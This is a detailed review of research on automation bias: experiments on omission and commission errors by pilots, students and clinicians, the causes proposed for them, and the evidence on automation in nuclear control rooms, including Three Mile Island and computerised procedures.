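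Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested 42 students on a task closer to factory work. The students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred except in a small window that the student moved with a mouse, which let the researchers record where each student looked and for how long. Some students worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with the defects marked in red. (The robot did not really inspect anything, and the researchers supplied the marks.)

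The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but it then missed five of the last 24 defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, while students with the robot found 3.30. Both groups searched about the same area of each board for about the same time, so the students with the robot apparently looked at some defects without noticing them.

The experiment by Cymek and colleagues provides weaker evidence than the other two. They report a statistically significant difference, but they apparently tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted. Testing in both directions would put the probability of a gap this large at 6 or 7 per cent if the robot had no effect.

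| Experiment | Missed without an aid | Missed when the aid was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka: gauges and map markers | 3% | 41% |
| Cymek and colleagues: circuit boards | 15% | 34% |
| Lyell and colleagues: unsafe drug orders | 49% | 78% |

The increase ranges from 19 to 38 percentage points. The 1999 result looks the most dramatic partly because unaided students missed so little. A moving gauge with a marked red zone is easy to read, and people need an aid less for a task they already do almost perfectly than for one they often fail, such as the prescribing task.

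In some experiments, wrong advice has done more harm than missing advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes a simulated process-control task in which participants used an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either gave a wrong diagnosis or became unavailable. A control group never had an aid. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. Losing an aid is somewhat different from having one that silently misses a fault, though, because people can presumably tell that the aid is gone and start looking for themselves.

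*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found a similar mix of benefit and harm when participants had to detect aircraft on conflicting paths. Compared with when they worked manually, participants were more accurate if the aid was correct and made more errors if it was incorrect.

### Experts and very reliable aids

The 1999 experiment is strong evidence that an aid can cause omission errors, because both groups did the same task and faced the same events. Skitka concluded that general complacency did not cause these errors, since it would have affected the unaided students too. But the students had learned the task only that day. Professionals have practised habits of checking that might protect them, and they know that a missed warning could kill someone.

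Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better manually than with the aid. Experience therefore did not fully protect them, but one conflict is not enough to estimate how often controllers would miss others.

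The W/PANES aid was also far less reliable than most cockpit equipment. Students who noticed its failures were reminded every few minutes that it needed checking. Pilots may therefore check less than the students did. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more prone to automation bias when the automation was highly accurate. But a more reliable aid fails less often, so people could still miss fewer problems overall.

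Very reliable aids are hard to study because each participant sees so few failures. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was correctly identified by 34 per cent of participants and the false alarm by 67 per cent. The pattern was reversed in W/PANES, where students were more likely to follow a wrong directive than to miss an unannounced event.

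The 34 per cent figure suggests that people are poor at catching a rare failure, but it does not show how much the automation contributed, because some participants would presumably have missed the same target if they had searched the feeds themselves. Measuring the automation's effect would require a comparison group searching for that target unaided. It would also require many participants, because each person can miss the target only once.

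## Why do people follow an aid that is wrong?

People often follow wrong advice without realising that other information contradicts it. In one experiment, 11 of 88 people accepted a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Researchers recorded which readings each person opened, then asked what those readings had been. Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

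Most of the early experiments couldn't show whether a person had checked before making a commission error. Recording what people inspect can show this, but it doesn't explain why their attention lapsed. Sometimes they may have had good reason to check less.

### Proposed causes

Psychologists have proposed that people follow aids because they want to save mental effort, because they believe the aid is more capable than they are, or because they feel that they share responsibility with it. These causes can operate together.

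According to the effort explanation, people are "cognitive misers", who spend as little thought on a decision as they can. They may accept an aid's answer because checking it takes work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found some support for this in a simulated control task. People completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when they could verify a diagnosis from two readings, but 91.1 per cent when they also had to adjust the equipment and watch how it responded. People whose aid would carry out the repair for them skipped these laborious checks most often.

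On the other hand, students with an aid in W/PANES reported making as much effort as those without one, so if they saved any effort, they didn't notice.

There is also evidence that people expect machines to be better than humans. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant. Telling participants why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though they had also been told it made twice as many errors as they had.

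People may follow a wrong aid even when they don't overrate it. Students in the W/PANES experiment thought their aid was less reliable than it was, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong directives. Alberdi and colleagues found that breast-screening software could make some clinicians' decisions worse even when its users said they mistrusted it.

Skitka and her colleagues reported in 2000 that people who believed computers make better decisions were only slightly more likely to make commission errors. In their earlier work, where all the relevant information was easy to see, the same belief had strongly predicted who would follow the computer. This is probably because such beliefs matter most when a person can see both the computer's advice and the other information and has to choose between them. If the other information is hard to find, the result depends more on whether the person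 looks for it.

The evidence on shared responsibility is weaker. W/PANES students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors, but they answered that question after the task, so some may have been describing how they had behaved rather than what had caused it.

People can also follow an aid to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable at predicting behaviour. They still preferred to use the tools because these reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since the judges were responding to their institutions' incentives and did not overrate the tools.

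### Routes to a commission error

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire message may never have looked at the engine temperature. Or the pilot may have seen that it was normal but judged the message more credible, which psychologists call discounting. The pilot may also have looked at the gauge out of habit, without taking in what it showed.

Each proposed cause can act through more than one of these routes. A pilot who overrates the aid might not look at the gauge, or might look and discount the reading. A pilot who wants to save effort might also skip the gauge, or might glance at it without taking in the reading.

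The routes call for different remedies. A more prominent gauge could help a pilot who never looks at it, but not one who sees it and disbelieves it. Skitka thought such discounting would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to correct, and was relieved to find little sign of it.

Omission errors can arise in similar ways. For example, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that clinicians may become less cautious about borderline signs of cancer when they have software. A clinician working alone might call the patient back for more tests, while one with software might wait to see whether it marks the same area. Both have noticed the signs, but the clinician with software gives them less weight if the software doesn't mark them.

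### When the computer and gauges are equally visible

Skitka tested for discounting by giving 70 students the scenario in which a computer indicates a fault in engine 1 and the gauges indicate a fault in engine 2. The researchers made sure each student understood both recommendations. The students then made 18 choices about which engine to turn off.

Before each choice, participants learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Each source's reliability could be high, moderate (80 per cent) or 50 per cent. Skitka's report gives the high figure as 90 per cent in some places and 99 per cent in others.

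She scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students followed the computer almost exactly half the time. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be between about 46 and 55 per cent, which rules out a large overall preference but not a small one.

Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they chose the computer slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. The distance to the airport had no overall effect.

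Although the average score was near zero, the most common individual scores were −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka concluded that some students systematically favoured the gauges and others the computer. But many students may have had a preference that only affected ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were equally reliable in the other six. A student who always followed the more reliable source would therefore score +0.33 by choosing the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges in every tie.

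If people discounted gauges simply because a computer disagreed with them, they should have done so here. Skitka therefore inferred that students made the commission errors in W/PANES mainly because they didn't check the gauges.

The inference is reasonable for W/PANES, where students knew the gauges were always right. It is less secure for real cockpits, because nobody gives a pilot an exact reliability figure before each decision. A pilot who overestimates the computer's reliability could see a contradictory gauge and still follow the computer. The scenario study could not detect this, because the researchers corrected the overestimate in advance. They also confirmed that everyone understood the readings, so the study could not detect people who look without taking anything in.

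### A preference for acting

In the aircraft scenario, both sources recommended turning off an engine. Skitka gave 69 other students a scenario in which one source recommended doing nothing. They imagined driving home late in a new car with an on-board computer. For half, the computer warned that the engine had no oil pressure and told them to stop, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed a problem but the computer found none.

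The average score was −0.01, so again students showed no overall preference for the computer. But they tended to favour whichever source implied that they should stop. This happened in eight of the nine combinations of computer and gauge reliability, all except the one where the gauges were highly reliable and the computer was right only half the time.

Students preferred stopping when they imagined being in a safe neighbourhood, but not when they imagined an unsafe one. Skitka found a preference for acting in her reactor scenario too.

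She called this an action bias, because some students acted on the less reliable source. But stopping may have been sensible. A driver who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of ruining a £3,000 engine by driving on faces an expected loss of £600, which is more than most tows cost. It can be worth acting on a warning that is probably false if ignoring a real problem would do much more harm than responding to a false alarm.

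A preference for acting might still explain some of the commission errors in W/PANES, but it can't easily explain all of them. When three gauges entered their red zones together, for example, the aid's directive could be to press the wrong button. Pressing either button was an action, yet students tended to follow the aid.

### Recording what people inspect

Bahner, Manzey and their colleagues found a more direct way to separate the routes. Their participants supervised a simulated space capsule's life-support system, which controlled conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something failed, an alarm came on and an aid offered a diagnosis. The participant then decided whether to accept the diagnosis and order the repair.

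The screen hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so the researchers could record every reading a participant opened before ordering a repair. They had also worked out which readings a participant would need to confirm or reject each diagnosis.

In two studies published in 2008, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed an aid's wrong diagnosis. In one of the same group's experiments, about 80 per cent of those who erred had checked too little, while about 20 per cent had seen all the information they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. This fits Skitka's conclusion that most commission errors come from not checking.

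Two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012 complicate this explanation. In the first, 56 engineering students trained for one long session and took part in another. Fourteen worked without an aid throughout, and the other 42 had one of three aids for part of the second session. The researchers told these 42 that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check every diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got the 19th wrong.

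The second experiment, with 88 other engineering students, produced the result described at the start of this section. Half of the students had already seen the aid fail once, and only two of them followed its wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People using an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Had checked too little | 7 | 6 |
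| Had opened everything needed | 11 | 5 |

In the first experiment, 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify. Yet most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so a researcher who only counted clicks would have considered them careful.

### Looking without taking it in

The time those 11 people spent on each reading suggests that most of them didn't notice the contradiction, rather than noticing it and discounting it. Participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who accepted it spent about as long as usual. If they had been trying to resolve the contradiction, they would probably have slowed down too.

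Manzey and colleagues designed the second experiment to test this. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the participant answered questions about which readings they had checked and what those readings showed.

Of the five people who had opened everything and still followed the aid, three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. They remembered what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been right. A fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although this person had opened both, according to the records. The fifth remembered the contradictory evidence accurately but could give no clear reason for ignoring it.

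Poor memory in general is unlikely to explain this, because all but four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis recalled every reading they had needed. Still, the questions tested memory rather than perception, so the three who reported a normal flow may have registered the low reading and then misremembered it, much as the pilots in the 1998 study recalled signs of fire that had never appeared. Asking straight away makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

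Manzey and colleagues compare the effect to inattentional blindness, in which people look at something but don't notice it because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite a simulator study that tracked pilots' eyes and found that some pilots looked at the indicator for their flight computer's mode and still made a mode error. The students who inspected circuit boards with a robot may have done something similar.

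The evidence that people look at readings without taking them in is suggestive, but the part from direct questioning comes from only four people. The laboratory setting may also have made this look more common than it is, because the researchers had told participants to check every diagnosis, and some may have clicked through the readings mainly for that reason. In a workplace where nobody insists on a check, the same people might not look at all.

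### Competition for attention

The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggests that an automated system's constant reliability is one reason attention lapses. Participants who also had other flight tasks detected 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 per cent when it varied.

People easily noticed the automation's failures when they had nothing else to do, so those with several tasks presumably focused on the ones that needed the most attention. People would naturally neglect a system that behaves consistently, while changes in its reliability may remind them to keep watching.

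This pattern may not require a complacent attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of human performance that reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the effect of varying reliability. The model is a network of simple connected units, which cannot feel complacent. Its match with human performance does not prove that people work in the same way.

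Competition between tasks cannot fully explain automation bias. Lyell and colleagues found the bias in medical students who had only one task, so an aid can mislead even people who have time to check it.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in one model. They argued that both largely come from how people allocate their attention. How much attention people give depends on the person, the situation and the automation. For example, bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only helping to analyse the problem. Workload, time pressure and accountability also matter.

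Manzey and colleagues describe how experience with an aid could change a person's behaviour. Each time the aid is right, the person trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Because the aid is usually right, checking less has no bad consequences, so the person continues to do it. A failure reduces trust, sometimes sharply, and leads the person to check more.

Their second experiment supported this account better for trust than for behaviour. Trust rose as the aid gave correct diagnoses, dropped after a failure, and then took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But people did not check significantly less as the session went on, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one than those who had seen five. People who had seen an early failure also kept checking thoroughly after their trust had begun to recover. Perhaps a few hours is too short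 for carelessness to develop, whereas operators may use the same aid for years.

Manzey and colleagues write that the model explains "at least most kinds" of automation bias as effects on attention, which also leaves some room for discounting. The one participant who understood the contradictory readings and ignored them would need a different explanation.

### Is it rational to check a reliable aid less often?

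Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected to the way researchers used the word "complacency". People can't watch everything at once, so they should look less often at equipment that rarely fails. Even operators who divide their attention sensibly in this way will occasionally miss a failure, so a missed failure does not prove that someone was complacent.

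Moray also thought the word "complacency" unfairly blamed operators. Aerossurance quotes a 2000 paper in which he and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Wickens and Dixon, whom Alberdi and colleagues cite, suggested that busy operators may know an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it, to save their attention for other tasks.

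Suppose that checking an aid's diagnosis takes an operator away from other work for 30 seconds, at a cost of £2. The aid is wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses, and acting on a wrong diagnosis costs £1,000. The expected cost of not checking is £1 per diagnosis (1/1,000 × £1,000), so it is cheaper to accept the diagnosis than to check it.

An operator who follows this policy will eventually make a commission error. The error will look careless afterwards, because a 30-second check would have prevented a £1,000 loss. But preventing that loss would have taken about 1,000 checks, which would have cost £2,000 in total.

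If a wrong diagnosis costs £100,000 instead, the expected cost of not checking is £100, and the operator should check every time. The operator should also check if the harm stays at £1,000 but the aid is wrong once in 100 diagnoses, because the expected cost is then £10. An inattentive check that catches only half the errors is worth less, because it prevents only half of the expected harm.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows how often the aid is wrong, but that rate can change if a sensor wears out or the plant changes in a way the aid's designers did not expect. An operator who never checks is unlikely to notice until something goes wrong. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when the effort of each one slightly outweighs the harm it is likely to prevent.

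Bahner, Manzey and their colleagues answered part of Moray's objection by measuring directly how thoroughly people checked the aid. They compared the readings each person opened with the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. By this standard, a person who opens too few of the needed readings is complacent even if the aid is right. Someone who opens them all can still make an error without being complacent.

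By the same standard, participants looked fairly efficient. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, they gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but still completed about 93.5 per cent of the essential steps. A less detailed measure would have shown only that they were checking less.

However, the list of essential readings specifies how to verify a diagnosis, not whether verification is worth the effort. Participants received €70 for completing the study, and choosing the wrong repair put no one at risk of suffocation. In these experiments, "complacent" means that people did less than the researchers had told them to, which may still have been a reasonable choice.

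*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of the tasks is automated, then compares this with how participants in earlier research behaved. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the ideal, as the complacency explanation would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

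In the same model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. That conflicts with the simple calculation above, where a more reliable aid needs less checking, so the result probably depends on the costs in that simulation. It still shows how hard it is to specify the right amount of checking, even for a laboratory task.

Moray's objection is strong against inferring complacency from a missed failure alone, but much weaker where a check is quick and an error could be disastrous. For example, the pilots who received a false fire message could have looked at the other engine indicators in seconds.

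### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, use the difference between not checking evidence and discounting it to decide what people are to blame for. In what they call weak automation bias, a person follows an aid without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person pays attention to that evidence but follows the aid anyway.

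Some writers regard weak automation bias as a form of negligence. A pilot who shuts down an engine without looking at the gauges may intend no harm, but checking them is part of the job. Strong automation bias involves a different fault, which they call epistemic deference, or treating the aid's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from the aid. They argue that people who do this give up some of their autonomy and fail in their duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high.

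Neither kind of blame applies if the evidence was accessible only in theory. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases where checking would have been unreasonably hard for the operator, for example because of the workload or a badly designed display. This exclusion partly answers Moray's complaint, because an employer who gives an operator ten seconds per decision can't fairly blame them for not checking.

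A 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues has been cited as an example of strong automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without help from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. This improved 29 of the estimates, but in the other 38 the expert abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one.

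Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's actual abilities justify, however confident the person feels. They are replying to a possible objection that the experts were behaving rationally, since deferring to the AI could have been the best choice if they were unsure of their own estimates and it had been helpful before. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that its data contain too few people with this kind of income, yet defers to it because it is usually accurate.

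The loan officer seems to be at fault because they have a specific reason to doubt the AI about this applicant, which the pathologists may not have had. Deferring made the pathologists' estimates worse slightly more often than it made them better (38 to 29), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows that experts sometimes abandon correct judgments for wrong advice, but it is weaker evidence that they were unreasonable to do so.

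Accidents can be even harder to classify. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. This suggests strong automation bias, although knowing that a system makes mistakes is different from having evidence that it is wrong about a particular aircraft. A crew that believes a missile is approaching has very little time to look for that evidence.

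People who look without taking anything in don't fit either category well. The four participants in the second process-control experiment had opened every reading that the procedure required, so they were not negligent in the way that someone who never checks is. They apparently believed sincerely that the readings agreed with the aid, so they had not knowingly put its judgment above the evidence. An investigator with only the click records might wrongly accuse them of ignoring clear evidence.

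## What is known about automation bias in nuclear control rooms?

Skitka and Mosier found automation bias in pilots and students. Their only reactor study used students rather than nuclear operators, and those students showed no overall preference for the computer.

Other researchers have studied licensed reactor operators using computerised procedures and automated controls. They saw crews catch a computer's mistakes, and heard of at least one crew that did not. But these studies did not measure how often operators make omission or commission errors, so the evidence is much weaker than for pilots.

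### Students and an imaginary reactor

Skitka asked 61 students to imagine they were shift supervisors at a nuclear plant, where gauges and a computer both monitored the reactor core. For half the students, the computer reported that the core was overheating and recommended an emergency shutdown, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated overheating and the computer found nothing wrong.

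Each student made 18 choices about whether to shut down the reactor. Skitka varied how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and what would happen if an overheating reactor kept running. In half the choices there was no danger to health, and in the other half radioactivity could harm people living nearby. In every choice, a shutdown could leave thousands of residents without electricity for hours.

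As in the aircraft and car scenarios, a choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.04, so students followed the computer about 52 per cent of the time. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be between about 44 and 60 per cent, so students may have had a moderate preference for either source.

Students had a much clearer preference for shutting down. They shut down the reactor in about 68 per cent of choices when the computer recommended it (average score 0.36) and about 69 per cent when the gauges indicated that it was needed (average score −0.38). The preference was stronger when a mistake could release radioactivity. Students also gave more weight to a source when it was more reliable.

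As with stopping the car, shutting down the reactor can be sensible even when the warning comes from the less reliable source. Suppose the computer is right 80 per cent of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90 per cent of the time and show normal readings. If their errors are independent and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, the chance that the core is overheating is still 31 per cent. Many people would accept a power cut to avoid that risk. In a real plant overheating is rare, as a supervisor would know, so the chance would be far smaller.

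As in the other scenarios, the students did not have to look for the gauge readings, so the study could not test whether people would check them. The students also had no training, written procedures or crew to consult. Their choices are therefore poor evidence for or against automation bias in reactor operators.

### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power. It led to far-reaching changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* attributes the accident to a combination of equipment failures, design problems and human error.

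At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that it was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping through it as steam.

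The operators also could not see how much water covered the core. The vessel that held the core was always full in normal operation, so the designers had not given it a water-level instrument. The staff relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and assumed that the core was covered as long as this level was high enough. Alarms rang and warning lights flashed, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant.

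Emergency pumps were adding water, which threatened to fill the pressuriser completely, so the operators cut back the flow. They had also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as the pressure fell. The core overheated and partly melted. The plant released a small amount of radioactivity, with no detectable health effects.

The mistake about the valve looks most like automation bias. The staff trusted an indication and missed a fault that it did not show, much as in an omission error. However, the NRC describes other instruments as inadequate or misleading. The falling pressure and vibrating pumps were clues, but the crew would have had to work out what they meant, so their mistake was less like overlooking obvious evidence. A valve indicator is also the kind of instrument people would normally use to check an automated aid.

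The alarms are a different problem, because an operator who overlooks an important alarm among many others has missed a correct warning.

Cutting back the emergency cooling was the reverse of automation bias. The automatic system was correctly adding water, but the operators overrode it because they trusted their own interpretation of the pressuriser level. The older nuclear term for this is an error of commission, but automation researchers call it disuse.

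Lackman and Söderlund (2013), in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, report that after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, nuclear plants tended to add automation and give operators fewer ways to stop automatic safety functions. International requirements now call for automatic systems to handle foreseeable emergencies on their own for about 30 minutes, so that operators have time to think before they intervene. At one Swedish plant in the study, operators could not intervene in most safety functions.

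This protects a plant from operators who wrongly override a system, but operators must also be able to act when the automation fails. At Forsmark in Sweden in 2006, a short circuit outside the plant damaged its power supplies. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but two of the four emergency diesel generators did not connect, and the operators could no longer see the position of the control rods. After 22 minutes they connected the generators by hand and could confirm where the rods were. Investigators concluded that a meltdown would have been likely if all four power systems had failed and nobody had intervened for eight hours.

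The Forsmark operators did not take missing information as a sign that all was well, as someone making an omission error might have done. But Forsmark and Three Mile Island are each only one case. Lackman and Söderlund point out that there is usually no incident report when operators prevent an incident early. A collection of accidents will therefore include most of the operators' serious failures and few of their successes.

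### Crews using computerised procedures

Reactor crews respond to emergencies by working through written procedures. A computerised version can read plant data, check whether the conditions for each step are met, and indicate which procedure to follow next. It could lead to omission errors if it fails to detect a problem and to commission errors if it sends the crew to the wrong procedure.

The NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002) describes crews from Beznau, a Swiss nuclear plant, training with a computerised procedure system in a full-scale simulator. Their control room was also getting a new alarm system and new graphic displays. Researchers saw three cases in which the computerised procedures gave inappropriate guidance, and the crew overrode it each time.

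In one of these cases, a sensor failed during a simulated coolant leak. The false reading led the system to recommend a procedure for a reactor that is still producing nuclear power after it should have shut down. The crew started the procedure, but realised the mistake when a step called for emergency boration (adding boron to the coolant to slow the nuclear reaction). They checked other readings and stopped following the procedure.

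The crew caught this mistake later than they might have. The shift engineer knew all along that the warning was false, but did not know that the crew had changed procedures. The supervisor may not have known about the change either, because a button for the new procedure had replaced the usual button for the next step. The display also marked the data as poor, which the supervisor apparently missed. Whether this counts as a commission error depends on whether a researcher scores the choice of procedure or the final response.

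In another case, the crew predicted how fast the reactor would cool more accurately than the computer did. The computer used the average rate over the past hour, while the operators considered upcoming events, such as an injection of emergency water that would cool the plant further.

The training manager also told the researchers about at least one crew that did not notice the system was wrong and followed its inappropriate instructions. This seems to be a commission error by a professional reactor crew, though the researchers did not see it. The three observed successes and one reported failure can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted how often the system gave wrong guidance across all the training sessions.

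The new system also changed how the crew worked together. With paper procedures, the supervisor had to ask the operators at the control panels for each reading. The computer supplied these readings directly, which left the panel operators free to watch the plant. They could notice when the procedure did not fit the situation, but only if they knew which procedure the supervisor was using. One supervisor said of the system, "You know the information is correct," but the information was incorrect when the sensor failed.

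A simulated steam leak led to a different failure of communication. The panel operators found the leak and closed valves to stop it, but did not tell the supervisor. When the computerised procedure reached the step that checked for such a leak, everything looked normal, and the supervisor never learned that there had been a major fault. This was not an omission error in the usual sense, because the computer was right and the crew had already fixed the problem. But in a similar case, the fault might still need attention.

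The NRC's earlier *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (1995) did count errors. In it, 16 licensed operators worked in pairs at a scaled-down reactor facility at North Carolina State University. Each pair dealt with a small loss of coolant and a ruptured steam generator tube, using paper procedures for one and computerised procedures for the other.

Operators made about half as many errors with the computer, although the difference was statistically significant only for the loss of coolant. They took longer to begin responding, an average of 297 seconds instead of 209. The author thought the gain in accuracy mattered more than the delay.

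The study counted any departure from the shortest correct sequence of actions as an error, so it did not distinguish between omission and commission errors, even in the older nuclear sense. This way of counting may also have exaggerated the computer's advantage. Several operators said that paper let them skip ahead to see what was coming, which counted as an error if they left the expected sequence. The computer did not let them skip ahead. The study compared paper only with a working computer system, so it could not show how operators would respond to a faulty one.

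### When highly automated plants fail

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, has run simulator experiments on automation since the late 1990s. Some of this research bears on the lumberjack effect, the idea that more automation improves performance while it works but makes performance worse when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Automation bias could contribute to the effect, but so could other factors, such as a loss of skill.

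Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four nuclear experiments and found little sign of the expected decline in operators' performance. In the most highly automated experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases of operators losing track of the plant, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the decline was absent.

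The researchers had less success with a 1998 experiment that compared realistic high-automation scenarios with low-automation ones. When they tried to confirm which scenarios were more automated, they could get almost any classification, depending on whether they counted the automatic devices, how long those devices were active, or how much the operators did by hand. It is hard to test whether more automation makes performance worse if researchers can't agree on which task is more automated.

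The other two experiments, both from 2002, varied how much of a procedure the computer carried out. In the experiment on a French simulator, people did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and the amount of automation had no detectable effect on how they handled failures. But the statistics suggest there were only about six participants, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Their background is also unclear, because Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators. The experiment at Halden used licensed operators, and its results did not fit the lumberjack effect either.

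Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later tested the lumberjack effect in a full-scale simulator with licensed crews, arguing that the evidence for it in complex work appeared to be weak. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the experiment was not a proper test. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between the benefit of automation when it works and the harm when it fails, so an experiment that shows no benefit is a poor test for the harm. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary of the 2002 Halden experiment lists no such benefit in routine work.

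This dispute is about how well crews perform overall, so settling it would not show how often operators follow a wrong recommendation or miss a fault the computer does not report. An operator could respond poorly to a failure without having trusted the automation too much.

Newer work at Halden may come closer to answering that question. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes experiments in which single operators run a simulated small modular reactor. In some scenarios, the automation masks a fault, as happened on the China Airlines 747. An operator who sees nothing wrong and stops looking could make an omission error.

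Displays that show what the automation is doing might help, but the results are mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that such displays improved performance when the automation controlled individual components, but did not find the same benefit when it carried out procedures.

### Why the aviation evidence is stronger

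In the 1998 study of pilots, researchers planted failures and counted omission and commission errors separately, and the icing experiment had an unaided group. The nuclear studies used realistic simulators, and several used licensed operators, but none combined planted failures, separate counts of the two error types, and an unaided group.

Lackman and Söderlund found that most experiments on how automation affects operators came from aviation. In the nuclear experiment they describe, Lin and colleagues (2010) tested 20 engineering students. Automation reduced the students' mental workload, but they understood the situation best when they still took part in decisions.

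The NRC now has a research facility that runs experiments with novices, operators and formerly licensed operators. Using all three groups could help researchers learn whether results from students apply to professionals. The NRC also reviewed research on adaptive automation, which changes how much it does as conditions change. It reported that these systems helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, but that the research was limited.

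Pilots' error rates may not apply to reactor operators. A control room crew has written procedures and several people who can check each other, and it often has more time than a pilot during an approach. But the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* predicts that operators of new plants will do little by hand in routine operation and will depend entirely on displays to detect problems. Reactor operators could therefore be either less or more prone to automation bias than pilots.

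### AI in nuclear safety review

Nuclear safety also depends on people outside the control room, such as the engineers who review a plant's safety documents before a regulator approves it. In the July conference paper *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) considers what could happen if AI systems help these engineers by summarising documents, checking them against regulations and flagging possible problems.

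A reviewer using AI to check a safety case could make both types of error. They might overlook a weakness because the AI did not flag it, or accept the AI's finding that a design meets a requirement when the documents show otherwise. Even an AI system that is 95 per cent accurate would make about 20 mistakes in checking 400 requirements, and a reviewer who had found its previous answers correct might not look for them.

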